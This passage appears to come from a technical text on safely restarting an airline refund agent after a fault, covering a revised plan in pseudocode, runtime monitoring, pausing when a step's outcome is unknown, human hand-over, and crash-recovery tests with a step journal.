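| Confirmation e-mail | No entry | Nothing in the sent folder | Not sent |

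The old plan no longer fits because it begins with an active booking and would try to cancel it again. The planner has to write a new one from the current state, and the verifier has to check it. In the notation used earlier, it might be:

```
LOOKUP:   resv = Get-Resv(rid)                              → STATUS
STATUS:   paid = Refund-Status(refund_id)                   → DECIDE
DECIDE:   if resv.cancelled and paid = "no"                 → PAY
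          if resv.cancelled and paid = "yes"                → DONE
          otherwise                                         → HAND_OVER
PAY:      Refund-Resv(rid, resv.refund_due, refund_id)      → DONE
```

The plan checks the refund's status again in case it has changed since the comparison. It reuses the original identifier in case the first request is still in progress. If the status is unknown, the plan hands the case to a person.

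The runtime monitor also needs the trace from before the stop, so that it counts any payments the agent has already made. But the agent has to repeat its earlier lookups, because their results may be out of date.

The agent should stay switched off if nobody knows what caused the fault, or if the cause is still in the agent's memory or the airline's records. Once back on, it should not work on any case whose result nobody can establish. An employee can finish that case and should record the result where the agent will look for it.

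Software can enforce the pause when a step's result is unknown. *Nexus* (2026) reports six runs of a test in which an agent was killed just after an outside service had saved the third of six steps, but before the agent had recorded it. Without a journal of completed steps, the restarted agent repeated all three steps each time, for 18 duplicates in total. With the journal, the system paused at the third step and made no further changes until it received an explicit order to retry. The retry could still duplicate the third step, because the journal couldn't show whether that step had gone through.

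*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that companies run this kind of test on their own agents, using the step whose repetition would do the most damage. The airline could use a dummy payment system and kill its agent just after a refund goes through. When the agent restarts, it should return the recorded result, reach the same final state without paying again, or stop and report that the refund's status is unknown.
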